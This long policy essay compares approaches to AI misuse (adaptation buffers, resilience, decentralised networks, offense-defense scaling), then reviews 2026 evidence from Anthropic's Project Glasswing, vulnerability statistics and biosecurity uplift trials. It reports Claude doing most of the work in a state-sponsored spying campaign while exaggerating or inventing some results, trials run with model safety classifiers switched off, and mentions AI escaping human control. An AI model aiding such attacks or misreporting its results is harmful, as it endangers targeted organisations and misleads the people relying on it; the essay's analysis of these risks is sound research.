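In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner responds to a plan by Hendrycks and colleagues to keep the most dangerous AI away from terrorists. She accepts their account of the danger but thinks the plan would fail and threaten freedom if it were kept in place indefinitely.

Toner's reason is that the danger comes from a *fixed* level of ability. A government can track the world's most advanced AI by watching the largest data centres. But if a model with a certain level of ability can help a novice attack a power grid, models at that level will stay dangerous as they become cheaper to build. Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors would watch enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because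 ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widespread. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. To prepare for cyberattacks, they could train the operators of power and water systems, build the newest models into security software, and plan for recovery. To prepare for biological attacks, they could screen DNA orders, develop vaccines that work against many viruses, and stockpile protective equipment. Toner offers these as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field.

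Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying a capability's spread, for example by keeping new frontier models private for a while. Researchers can also lengthen it by predicting a capability before it arrives, so that defenders start sooner. If open-weight models trail closed ones by three months, tests that gave six months' warning of a dangerous ability would leave defenders nine months instead of three. On this view, a short government review of new models can be useful even though it could not contain them permanently.

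Nine months may be enough to update a web browser but not to replace the old computers in every hospital. Toner admits that her strategy might fail if several new threats arrived within a few years, or if a new technique suddenly made models that were already public much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She also doesn't expect adaptation to work well against an AI that escapes human control, because people have no experience of machines more capable than themselves.

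### The case for resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They favour many defences against AI risks, but call resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected and say it "must become central". In November they announced a new research organisation to study how institutions can adapt.

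In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting access to AI is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the restrictions, leaving a society that had relied on them with few other protections. Resilience spreads the defences out, so the failure of one matters less.

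Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent for decentralised defence is the early internet. Self-spreading programs called worms did billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers could take down large commercial websites. Companies responded by improving their browsers and operating systems, testing software automatically, and paying people who reported flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. The transition was painful, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that government help with security might have reduced the damage.

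They are wary of "extraordinary" interventions, which they identify by three features: acting on expected harms before anyone has demonstrated them, restricting people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypassing ordinary lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. By this test, paying for better hospital security is easy to justify, while an emergency order against an AI company is much harder to justify.

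Resilience still needs an active government. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls for legislation, public money, early warnings and better protection for schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies. It argues plausibly that governments have neglected this work because many agencies and organisations would have to cooperate, whereas a president can act alone against a few AI companies.

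Kapoor and his co-authors expect AI to change society slowly because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. That makes sudden unemployment less of a worry, but it is a problem for decentralised defence, since an attacker can use a new model immediately, while a water company may need years to change how it works. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay recognises the attacker's advantage and therefore calls for investment to start now. Operators may also be adding new weak points. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it.

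Automation could remove some of the delay. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) proposes a "digital immune system" to work alongside export controls. Its models would learn what normal activity looks like in, say, a bank or a DNA supplier, then detect and contain anything unusual before a person noticed. Someone would still have to install the system in thousands of organisations and decide how far it may go in shutting down a service that only looks suspicious.

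### Goertzel's open networks

The proposals so far leave companies in charge of the most advanced AI. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argues that a decentralised network should run it instead. His team is building such a system, called Hyperon, to work on ordinary computers around the world with no central owner.

Goertzel denies that openness is safe in itself. He thinks its safety depends on seven "hinges":

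- whether advanced AI needs huge data centres that governments can watch
- whether people can see what a system is doing
- whether it improves gradually or suddenly
- whether someone can copy it and run the copy alone
- whether a large network stays ahead of such copies
- whether an early lead helps attackers or defenders more
- whether those in charge are both well-meaning and competent

He expects powerful AI to run on scattered hardware eventually, which would make a government monopoly impossible. An open network would then be safer than a secretive company or army, because thousands of people could inspect its reasoning and fix its faults.

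Goertzel agrees with many supporters of state control that ordinary open weights are dangerous because they can be copied. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, he proposes a network in which no part that a thief could take would contain the most dangerous abilities. The network would split the component that chooses each next step of reasoning into encrypted shares on many machines. Using a technique called secure multiparty computation, the machines would work out the next step together without any of them holding the whole component. A thief would have to corrupt a large group of machines, rebuild the network, or train an imitation by watching its answers.

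The scheme would make copying harder but would not prevent misuse. An authorised group could still ask the network for something terrible. The protection would also be weak while the network was small, and a single carelessly kept log file could reveal the secret. Goertzel also concedes that wealthy participants might take over the network's governance, that a determined state might rebuild it, and that an AI a tenth as capable could be enough for someone designing a pathogen.

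His argument is most useful as a list of conditions that any open system would have to meet. He has an obvious interest in the conclusion, and he has not shown that Hyperon can match the leading companies' models. If it cannot, people will learn little about the systems they fear most by inspecting it.

### When more effort helps the defender

Whether defence can succeed depends partly on what happens when both sides get better tools. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) found that, in models of land invasions and of hacking, extra investment on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

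If a wall covers only half a border, attackers can walk around it. Doubling its length closes the gap and makes the wall far more than twice as useful. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany went around in 1940. France had not extended them along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost.

Their hacking model concerns flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. If a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds a share *f* of them, the attacker finds 100*f* flaws. The defender misses a share 1 − *f* of these, so only the attacker knows about 100*f*(1 − *f*) flaws.

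| Share that each side finds (*f*) | Flaws that only the attacker knows, on average |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 25% | 19 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 75% | 19 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

When an attacker and a defender each find few of the flaws in a system, the defender has usually missed the ones the attacker finds. Better tools for both therefore help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws. Beyond that point they help the defender, who finds so many that few are left for the attacker alone. AI that finds flaws could make computers less safe for some years and safer afterwards, even if both sides always had the same AI.

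#### What the example assumes

The result depends on the program having a fixed set of flaws. Real programs keep changing, and each update can add flaws, so defenders have to find them faster than programmers create them. This makes it harder to reach the bottom row of the table and stay there.

The outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders have better tools. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side searches independently, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If the attacker finds 90 and the defender finds 50, the attacker can use about 45. If the attacker finds 50 and the defender finds 90, the attacker can use about 5. This is why giving defenders early access to the best models is valuable.

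Immediate repair is probably the most important assumption. Suppose both sides find 99 percent of the flaws, but the defender has repaired only half of those it found. The attacker can then use about 50 flaws instead of 1, twice the worst figure in the table. A hospital that cannot install the repairs therefore gains little from finding flaws faster.

Finally, the example treats the two searches as independent. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favour the defender. If both found exactly the same half of the flaws, a defender who repaired them promptly would leave the attacker none to exploit.

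#### The conditions for success

The same pattern appears in other conflicts that meet three conditions: a fully defended point is safe from attack, the defender can cover *every* point by spending enough, and the attacker cannot succeed overall without succeeding at one or more points. Under these conditions, enough investment eventually defeats the attack. The attacker's early advantage comes from gaps the defender has not yet closed.

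Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor works 90 percent of the time. If the enemy fires 10 missiles, one gets through on average. If both sides fire ten times as many, 10 get through. The ship could reduce the 10 to 1 by firing two interceptors at each missile, but it would then need twice as many interceptors as the attacker has missiles. It cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in one another's way.

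Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to later research. Their model therefore gives some reason for long-run optimism about software, if repairs keep up, but no reason to assume the same of biology.

### Objections and answers

#### The attacker chooses where to strike

One objection, from the forum essay that defended a state monopoly, is that an attacker can look for the least protected target. The flaw example partly supports this. When both sides find 99 percent of 100 flaws, the attacker has one to use on average, and a 63 percent chance of having at least one. Reducing that chance to about 10 percent would require both sides to find 99.9 percent.

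Advocates answer that one opening need not lead to a catastrophe. A program can run in a sealed-off part of a computer, so a flaw in it does not expose the rest, and a hospital with its own generator can keep running during an attack on the grid. Decentralisation can help if organisations use different systems. If they all depend on the same piece of software, a single flaw could expose thousands at once, even if they are independently owned.

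Incomplete protection can be enough to end an outbreak of a contagious disease. Suppose each infected person would infect three others, and cleaner air halves that to 1.5. The outbreak shrinks once that number falls below one. If 60 percent of people take precautions, as in Buterin's story, each of them has to prevent only a little over half of the infections they would otherwise cause. Many people may still fall ill before the outbreak ends.

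#### Some weapons may have no defence

Tabarrok (2023) argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that history gives reason for calm, because weapons have improved enormously yet the rate of deaths in conflict shows no clear long-run trend. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that this rate does not measure how easy it is to attack. For example, there is no good defence against a large nuclear attack, but governments have been afraid to start one, so few people have died that way.

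Supporters of d/acc also argue that strong defences in one field can make up for weak defences in another. Cannon made castles useless, but it is not clear that attackers have a greater advantage in war as a whole than they did a thousand years ago. This argument is reasonable for weapons that do limited damage, but not for a pathogen that could kill most of humanity, because secure computers would not protect anyone from it.

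The better answer is to block the other things an attacker needs. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out that a biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Suppliers can screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials without limiting AI output. But attackers will look for a supplier that does not screen, so governments may have to make screening mandatory. None of these measures would stop a superintelligence that could get around them, which is why Buterin keeps the soft pause in reserve.

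#### Who pays for defence?

Much of this protection is a public good, as Nielsen observed about safety in general, so private actors tend to buy too little of it. Suppose an air filter costs a shopkeeper $100 a year and saves the shop $20 in sick leave, while preventing $200 of illness among customers and their families. The filter is worth $220 to the town, but a shopkeeper considering only the business will not buy it. Similarly, when volunteers maintain widely used software, most of the benefit goes to strangers.

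Buterin wants to solve this without a central planner choosing the projects. One method is quadratic funding, in which a shared fund tops up private donations and gives more weight to the number of donors than to the size of their donations. In its basic form, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A project with a hundred donations of $1 would receive $10,000, if the fund could afford it, while a project with one donation of $100 would receive $100.

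He admits that this can become a popularity contest, in which visible products win all the money over the obscure software they depend on. In his newer proposal, deep funding, jurors decide which of two projects contributed more to a particular result. Competing AI models extend these decisions to thousands of other projects, and the models that best match the jurors' decisions get the most weight.

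These methods determine how to divide a fund, but someone has to provide the money. Liability could make companies pay for their own security, and philanthropists already support some vaccine and software projects. Protecting every hospital and water system would cost far more, and many of those who benefit would rather let others pay. A state can tax everyone who benefits without owning the AI or choosing every defence itself.

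## Is defence keeping up with attack in computer security?

Software companies, volunteer programmers and the people who run computer systems already practise decentralised defence. They publish counts of the flaws they find, the flaws they repair and the flaws attackers use. This makes computer security the best-measured test of whether private defenders can keep up as AI improves.

### From discovery to installation

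A flaw does no damage until an attacker finds it and reaches a computer that still has it. Defenders try to get there first, but the work passes through many hands:

| Step | Who does it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The software's maker or outside researchers, often using AI | Very little, now that AI has made searching cheap |
| Checking | Security specialists, who reproduce the flaw and judge how serious it is | Too few specialists |
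| Disclosure | The finder, who privately tells the people who maintain the software | Backlogs of confirmed flaws |
| Repair | The company that sells the software, or an open-source project's maintainers, who are often volunteers | Too few programmers |
| Installation | Businesses, hospitals, public agencies and individuals | Testing, old equipment and neglect |

By convention, someone who finds a software flaw gives the software's maintainers 90 days before publishing it. If they release a repair (a "patch") sooner, the finder waits about 45 days so that users can install it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Attackers can use the published details that help users fix the flaw. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm CrowdStrike found that 88 percent of attacks using publicly available demonstration code began within 48 hours of the code's publication.

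### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic withheld the model from the public, saying that no AI company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It gave selected organisations access for defensive work through Project Glasswing.

*Project Glasswing*, the home page of Anthropic's programme, lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

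After a month, the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software. That total depends largely on Anthropic's word, because the partners do not publish everything they find. Some gave their own figures. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious.

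In June Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, all of which had to meet its security requirements. The new group included power, water and healthcare organisations, which were largely missing from the first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on the software of most partners could affect more than 100 million people. The company has also restricted later versions, and only a small set of vetted organisations could use Mythos 5.1, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

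### Where repairs fall behind

Outsiders can measure Glasswing's results best in open-source software, which Anthropic itself scans. The company keeps an online ledger with a digital fingerprint of each flaw it has reported or plans to report. When it publishes the details, anyone can check them against the fingerprint.

The table compares totals from May and November. Coopersmith (2026) passed on the May figures for reports and repairs to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) published the November figures.

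| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Repaired, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, judged these results harshly in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found only 217 flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, and just 15 of those were new since September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 flaws had gone to maintainers.

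The figures of 217 and 629 differ because they use different definitions, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. The larger number includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a repair, even if they never replied to Anthropic. VulnCheck also compares the repairs with all 37,966 findings, most of which are unchecked candidates that no maintainer has seen. Many of the reports are also recent. In early September the ledger marked only about 2,100 flaws as reported, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), so most of the maintainers' 90-day periods had probably not run out by November.

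Even so, Anthropic's own figures show a serious delay. If all 629 repairs were for the 1,596 flaws it had reported by 22 May, about 60 percent of those flaws would still have had no known repair more than five months later. The true share is probably higher, since some of the repairs must have been for later reports. But some of the remaining flaws may be duplicates or faults that the maintainers see no need to fix.

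The delay begins before maintainers hear of a flaw. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 suspected flaws and confirmed 6,009, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports that had been through this review. It sent another 3,225 directly to maintainers without this review. Anthropic says human review is the slowest step, and that it has not yet reported many of the flaws it knows to be real.

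Someone else had also found some of the flaws in the queue. VulnCheck counts more than 1,600 of these duplicates and treats them mainly as a sign that Anthropic reports too slowly. They also suggest that an attacker, who would have no reason to report the flaws, could find them too.

Maintainers are struggling to keep up as well, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which sends findings without human review to projects that sign up. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, now asks people to report minor and moderate flaws in public so more volunteers can help assess and fix them. Attackers can read those reports too, so the project still handles serious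 flaws privately.

Companies repair flaws much faster when they can change the code themselves. Customers of Claude Security, a commercial tool that uses Anthropic's public models, repaired more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks, by Anthropic's count. A company with paid programmers can use AI to write repairs as well as find flaws, but a volunteer may not have time even to read the reports.

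### How many flaws attackers use

The surge extends far beyond Glasswing. By 13 November VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026, more than twice the total for 2025. FIRST, an association of security teams, had earlier forecast about 66,000 for the year (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*). VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to AI-assisted searching, but it credits Anthropic with only 442 of the year's flaws, about 0.5 percent, so most of this searching does not depend on Mythos.

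Microsoft released more than 1,400 fixes in October alone, exceeding its full-year record of 1,261, set in 2020. In *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, Krebs (2026) reports that the company credits language models for the volume, and that attackers were already using only one of the flaws. In November Microsoft fixed another 1,093 flaws, one of which attackers were already using (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). Customers can install many of these fixes in a single update, but larger updates put more strain on the staff who test and install them.

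According to VulnCheck, the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, or 1,363 flaws by mid-November. Because the total number of flaws has doubled, that share means about twice as many exploited flaws, though other counts show a smaller rise. The next table combines VulnCheck's timing figures with Google's data from Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) and a count of the US government's list of exploited flaws from KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). A "zero-day" is a flaw that attackers exploit before a repair is available.

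| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited per month (Google) | 10.5 | 18, January to August |
| Zero-days exploited per month (Google) | 8 | 11, January to August |
| Additions to the US government's list | 224 | 324, to 27 November |
| Median time from publication to exploitation (VulnCheck) | 120 days | 80 days, first half of the year |

All of these measures got worse, though more slowly than the number of published flaws grew. Researchers at Talos, Cisco's security research unit, found a similar gap, with published flaws rising 105 percent in a year and additions to the government's list rising 37 percent. They expect the surge to level off once AI has checked old code, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. That would fit Garfinkel and Dafoe's example about flaws, as long as programmers don't add new flaws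 as quickly as AI finds old ones.

The 1.4 percent figure is a poor measure of safety. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, because the published total has grown partly through a rule change that lets more organisations register flaws. A catalogue also includes only attacks that someone has noticed. One exploited flaw in a widely used program can do more damage than hundreds of obscure ones. These figures also don't measure the share of attacks that defenders stop, the *d* in the simple model of risk, because nobody counts all the attempts that fail.

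### Attacks in which AI did much of the work

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, and said the attackers had succeeded in a small number of cases. Claude had exaggerated or invented some of its results, so the attackers still had to check them. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and informed the authorities.

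In the most significant case from 2026, Google announced in May that it had found what it believed was the first zero-day exploit that criminals had developed with AI. The exploit could get past two-factor authentication, the second check that many services require after a password, in a widely used open-source system. The group had planned to use it on a large scale, but Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says that its early discovery may have prevented this. Google also told the software's maker about the flaw. Features of the code, such as excessive explanations and an invented severity rating, led Google to infer that AI had written the exploit, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026). These features are reasonable evidence, but they do not establish how much of the work a person did.

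Attackers have also used some of the flaws that Glasswing helped to find. VulnCheck knows of two among the 442 it credits Anthropic with finding, including a critical one in the publishing software Ghost.

Neither the spying campaign nor the criminals' plan came close to a catastrophe, and private companies detected both. Anthropic could watch the attackers it detected because they were using a model on its servers. Companies can't monitor downloaded open-weight models this way, so the known cases may underrepresent attacks that use them.

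### What the figures mean for state control

Opponents of a state monopoly can point out that defenders got Mythos first, found thousands of flaws with it and repaired some of the most widely used software in the world, without needing a government to own the model or direct the repairs. The number of published flaws doubled, but neither Google nor the US government recorded a matching rise in exploited flaws.

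Supporters of state control can use the same evidence. Anthropic itself considered the model too dangerous to release, and attackers need only one unrepaired flaw. Attackers are exploiting published flaws sooner, while many repairs to open-source software take months. Defenders also achieved these results while only vetted organisations could use the strongest hacking models, so the results cannot show what would happen if anyone could download such a model. That may become possible once open-weight models are as capable. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

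The supporters have the better case for temporarily restricting new models, but the figures do not show that a government should own them. If a state took over Anthropic, volunteers would have no more time to fix programs, and small hospitals would have no more staff to install the fixes. The figures are a stronger reason to fund that work, whoever controls the models. Google Cloud's head of security products expects AI to make software safer in the long run but warns of a "critical window of risk" during the transition (deSouza, 2026, *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*).

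How well defence is keeping up depends on who is defending. Large software makers are finding and fixing flaws at a record rate. Volunteer projects are falling behind, and organisations that install updates late gain little from existing repairs. Anthropic's count of 629 repaired flaws includes any repair that maintainers have released, even if few users have installed it.

### What governments contributed

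Governments have mostly helped private defenders test models and prioritise repairs. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks, which gave outside support to Anthropic's claims about the model. Security agencies in both countries also publish advice on limiting the damage from unrepaired flaws, such as using two-factor authentication and keeping detailed activity logs.

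The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the government's list of exploited flaws. Since June it has required federal agencies to set repair deadlines based on four questions: whether attackers can reach the system from the internet, whether they are already exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. In the worst cases, an agency must install the repair within three days and also check whether someone has already broken in. The requirement doesn't apply to hospitals or water companies, but they can use the same list and questions for free.

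Governments can also hinder defenders. Some agencies keep flaws secret for their own operations, and thieves have stolen tools built on them. The June export controls also cut off vetted defenders' access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. Leicht reports that the government refused to let Glasswing expand, but gives no date. Anthropic announced 150 new partners on 2 June, after consulting the government, so the refusal may have come earlier or concerned a later expansion.

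### Shared defence or private gatekeeping?

The work Glasswing supports is decentralised. Each partner searches its own software and decides what to repair, and none needs Anthropic's permission to release an update. Users who have never heard of Glasswing also benefit when they install a repair. The programme also fits Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer, since it gives defenders time to prepare before attackers have similar tools.

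Access to the model, however, is centralised. Anthropic chooses the partners, sets their security requirements and can withdraw the model, though the US government can overrule its choices. An organisation Anthropic turns away may stay vulnerable for longer than its competitors. Mythos also falls short of Buterin's d/acc because ordinary people cannot own or inspect it. Glasswing is therefore better described as a system in which a private company controls access to the model and many organisations make the repairs.

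Restricting access at first was reasonable, and so was starting with a small group of large software makers, since one repair to a common program can protect millions of people. But power, water and healthcare organisations were poorly represented among the partners chosen for the first two months, although Anthropic considers attacks on them potentially catastrophic.

The public ledger makes the company somewhat more accountable. VulnCheck used it to challenge Anthropic's results, and KIberblick then used it to check VulnCheck. But the ledger covers only the open-source work, and it does not show why one organisation gets access and another has to wait. By June, nearly 200 organisations had joined or received invitations, but Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. Those still without access must rely on weaker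 public models and on repairs that others make.

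## Is defence keeping up with attack in biology?

A software company can write a patch once and send it to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine takes months to develop, test and manufacture, and health workers then have to give it to people one at a time. Meanwhile, a contagious pathogen copies itself and travels with the people it infects.

For these reasons, both sides treat biology as the hardest case. Barnett and Scher doubt that speeding up defensive technology will work because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. Buterin disagrees, but concedes that a biological war waged by AI "would still be extremely dangerous".

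An attacker needs more than information. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its biological attacks killed nobody. The dispute is largely about how much of this practical difficulty an AI model can remove.

### What happened when novices used AI

The best evidence comes from a laboratory trial that the research organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use only the internet. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that modelled the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.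 They received safety training but no technical instruction.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three of the trial's core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded against 55 percent, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

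So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with these numbers would have detected it only about 36 percent of the time. Specialists and skilled forecasters had expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to finish, so they overestimated what novices could do with or without AI. The result makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

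Models from the same period helped much more with tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, some of which took up to 13 hours. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. The paper describes this as "4.16 times more accurate", but that figure is a ratio of odds, with a wide uncertainty range of 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with AI. The researchers randomly assigned only the 47 participants with scientific or technical backgrounds, while the other ten alternated between working with and without AI.

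Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four problem sets with expert results, although the experts had at most 30 minutes per question and no AI. AI made no clear difference on one long virology problem, for which everyone had received the key scientific paper. This suggests that much of AI's value elsewhere lay in finding the right information. About 90 percent of the AI users gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

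Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested planning instead. In the study, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without help from an unnamed model that was not yet public. Specialists then rated the plans without knowing which ones AI had helped with. The model made no material difference in the biology group, which had 139 people. It did make a material difference in the radiological group, so the method could detect a danger. Amazon says it fixed that problem before release.

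Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the rating scale, and appeared both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. This rule could miss smaller gains. The researchers balanced the groups for experience with AI but do not report assigning people at random.

### Why written tests and laboratory trials disagree

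In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. A few months later, novices with access to o3 and similar models did no better in the laboratory than novices without them.

This is partly because experts write the questions in such tests. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice a wrong answer. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. Text is also a poor way to teach manual skills, and both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* adds that older tests use images chosen for scientific papers, while daily laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous pictures.

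The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports on a review of the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND. The reviewers looked closely at a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 AI users as getting this step right, but only 29 had gone into the laboratory with a plan that could work. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41 percent, rather than the 21 percent implied by the original count.

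Some of the others might have failed in the lab anyway. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift. Lack of practical skill therefore looks like a weaker barrier than it did when the trial's results came out. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) also warns against relying on this barrier, because the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic laboratory skills.

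Even a good trial may overstate or understate the danger. Hong and colleagues gave participants an equipped laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. But the participants could not study outside the sessions, and 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. A determined attacker would probably make better use of AI.

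### What the developers report

Developers publish their own findings on a new model's abilities and risks in system cards. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not as having crossed its threshold for new ones. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

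Anthropic already assumes that several of its models could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons, as MCNAIR notes in an outside review of the decision on the later Mythos 5.1. The open question is whether a model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. MCNAIR wants Anthropic to run more tests with human participants and commission independent assessments.

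*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new tests include predicting the results of unpublished experiments, inventing methods for computational biology, and carrying out simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. These tasks require a researcher's skills. The best public trial covers novices using models from 2025, whereas developers are now most concerned about experts using models from 2026. METR expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, partly because success in original research is difficult to define.

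Companies already restrict some biological uses. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, but the public gets only Fable, which has biology safeguards, while biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Such safeguards also hinder legitimate research. In August, Anthropic reduced false alarms by making Fable 5 block about 85 percent fewer biology requests, though it still bars work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

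### The layers of defence

People can still stop a biological attack, or limit its effects, after the attacker has got advice from a model. Private organisations do much of this work, but governments pay for a large part of it.

| Layer | Who pays | Who runs it | Voluntary or compelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Suppliers and their customers | Suppliers, often with other firms' software | Mostly voluntary |
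| Early detection | Mainly governments | Health agencies, laboratories and contractors | Doctors must report some diseases; most other monitoring is optional |
| Protective equipment and clean air | Employers, building owners and households; governments for stockpiles | Mostly the same people | Some workplace rules; clean-air standards are mostly voluntary |
| Vaccines | Governments, charities and investors | Companies, under state regulators | Safety approval is compulsory; vaccination is usually a choice |

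#### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories can buy made-to-order DNA from companies. Suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on common rules, but companies outside it can ignore them.

Governments have mostly relied on advice and purchasing power. Under a US framework published in 2024, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that screen orders, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

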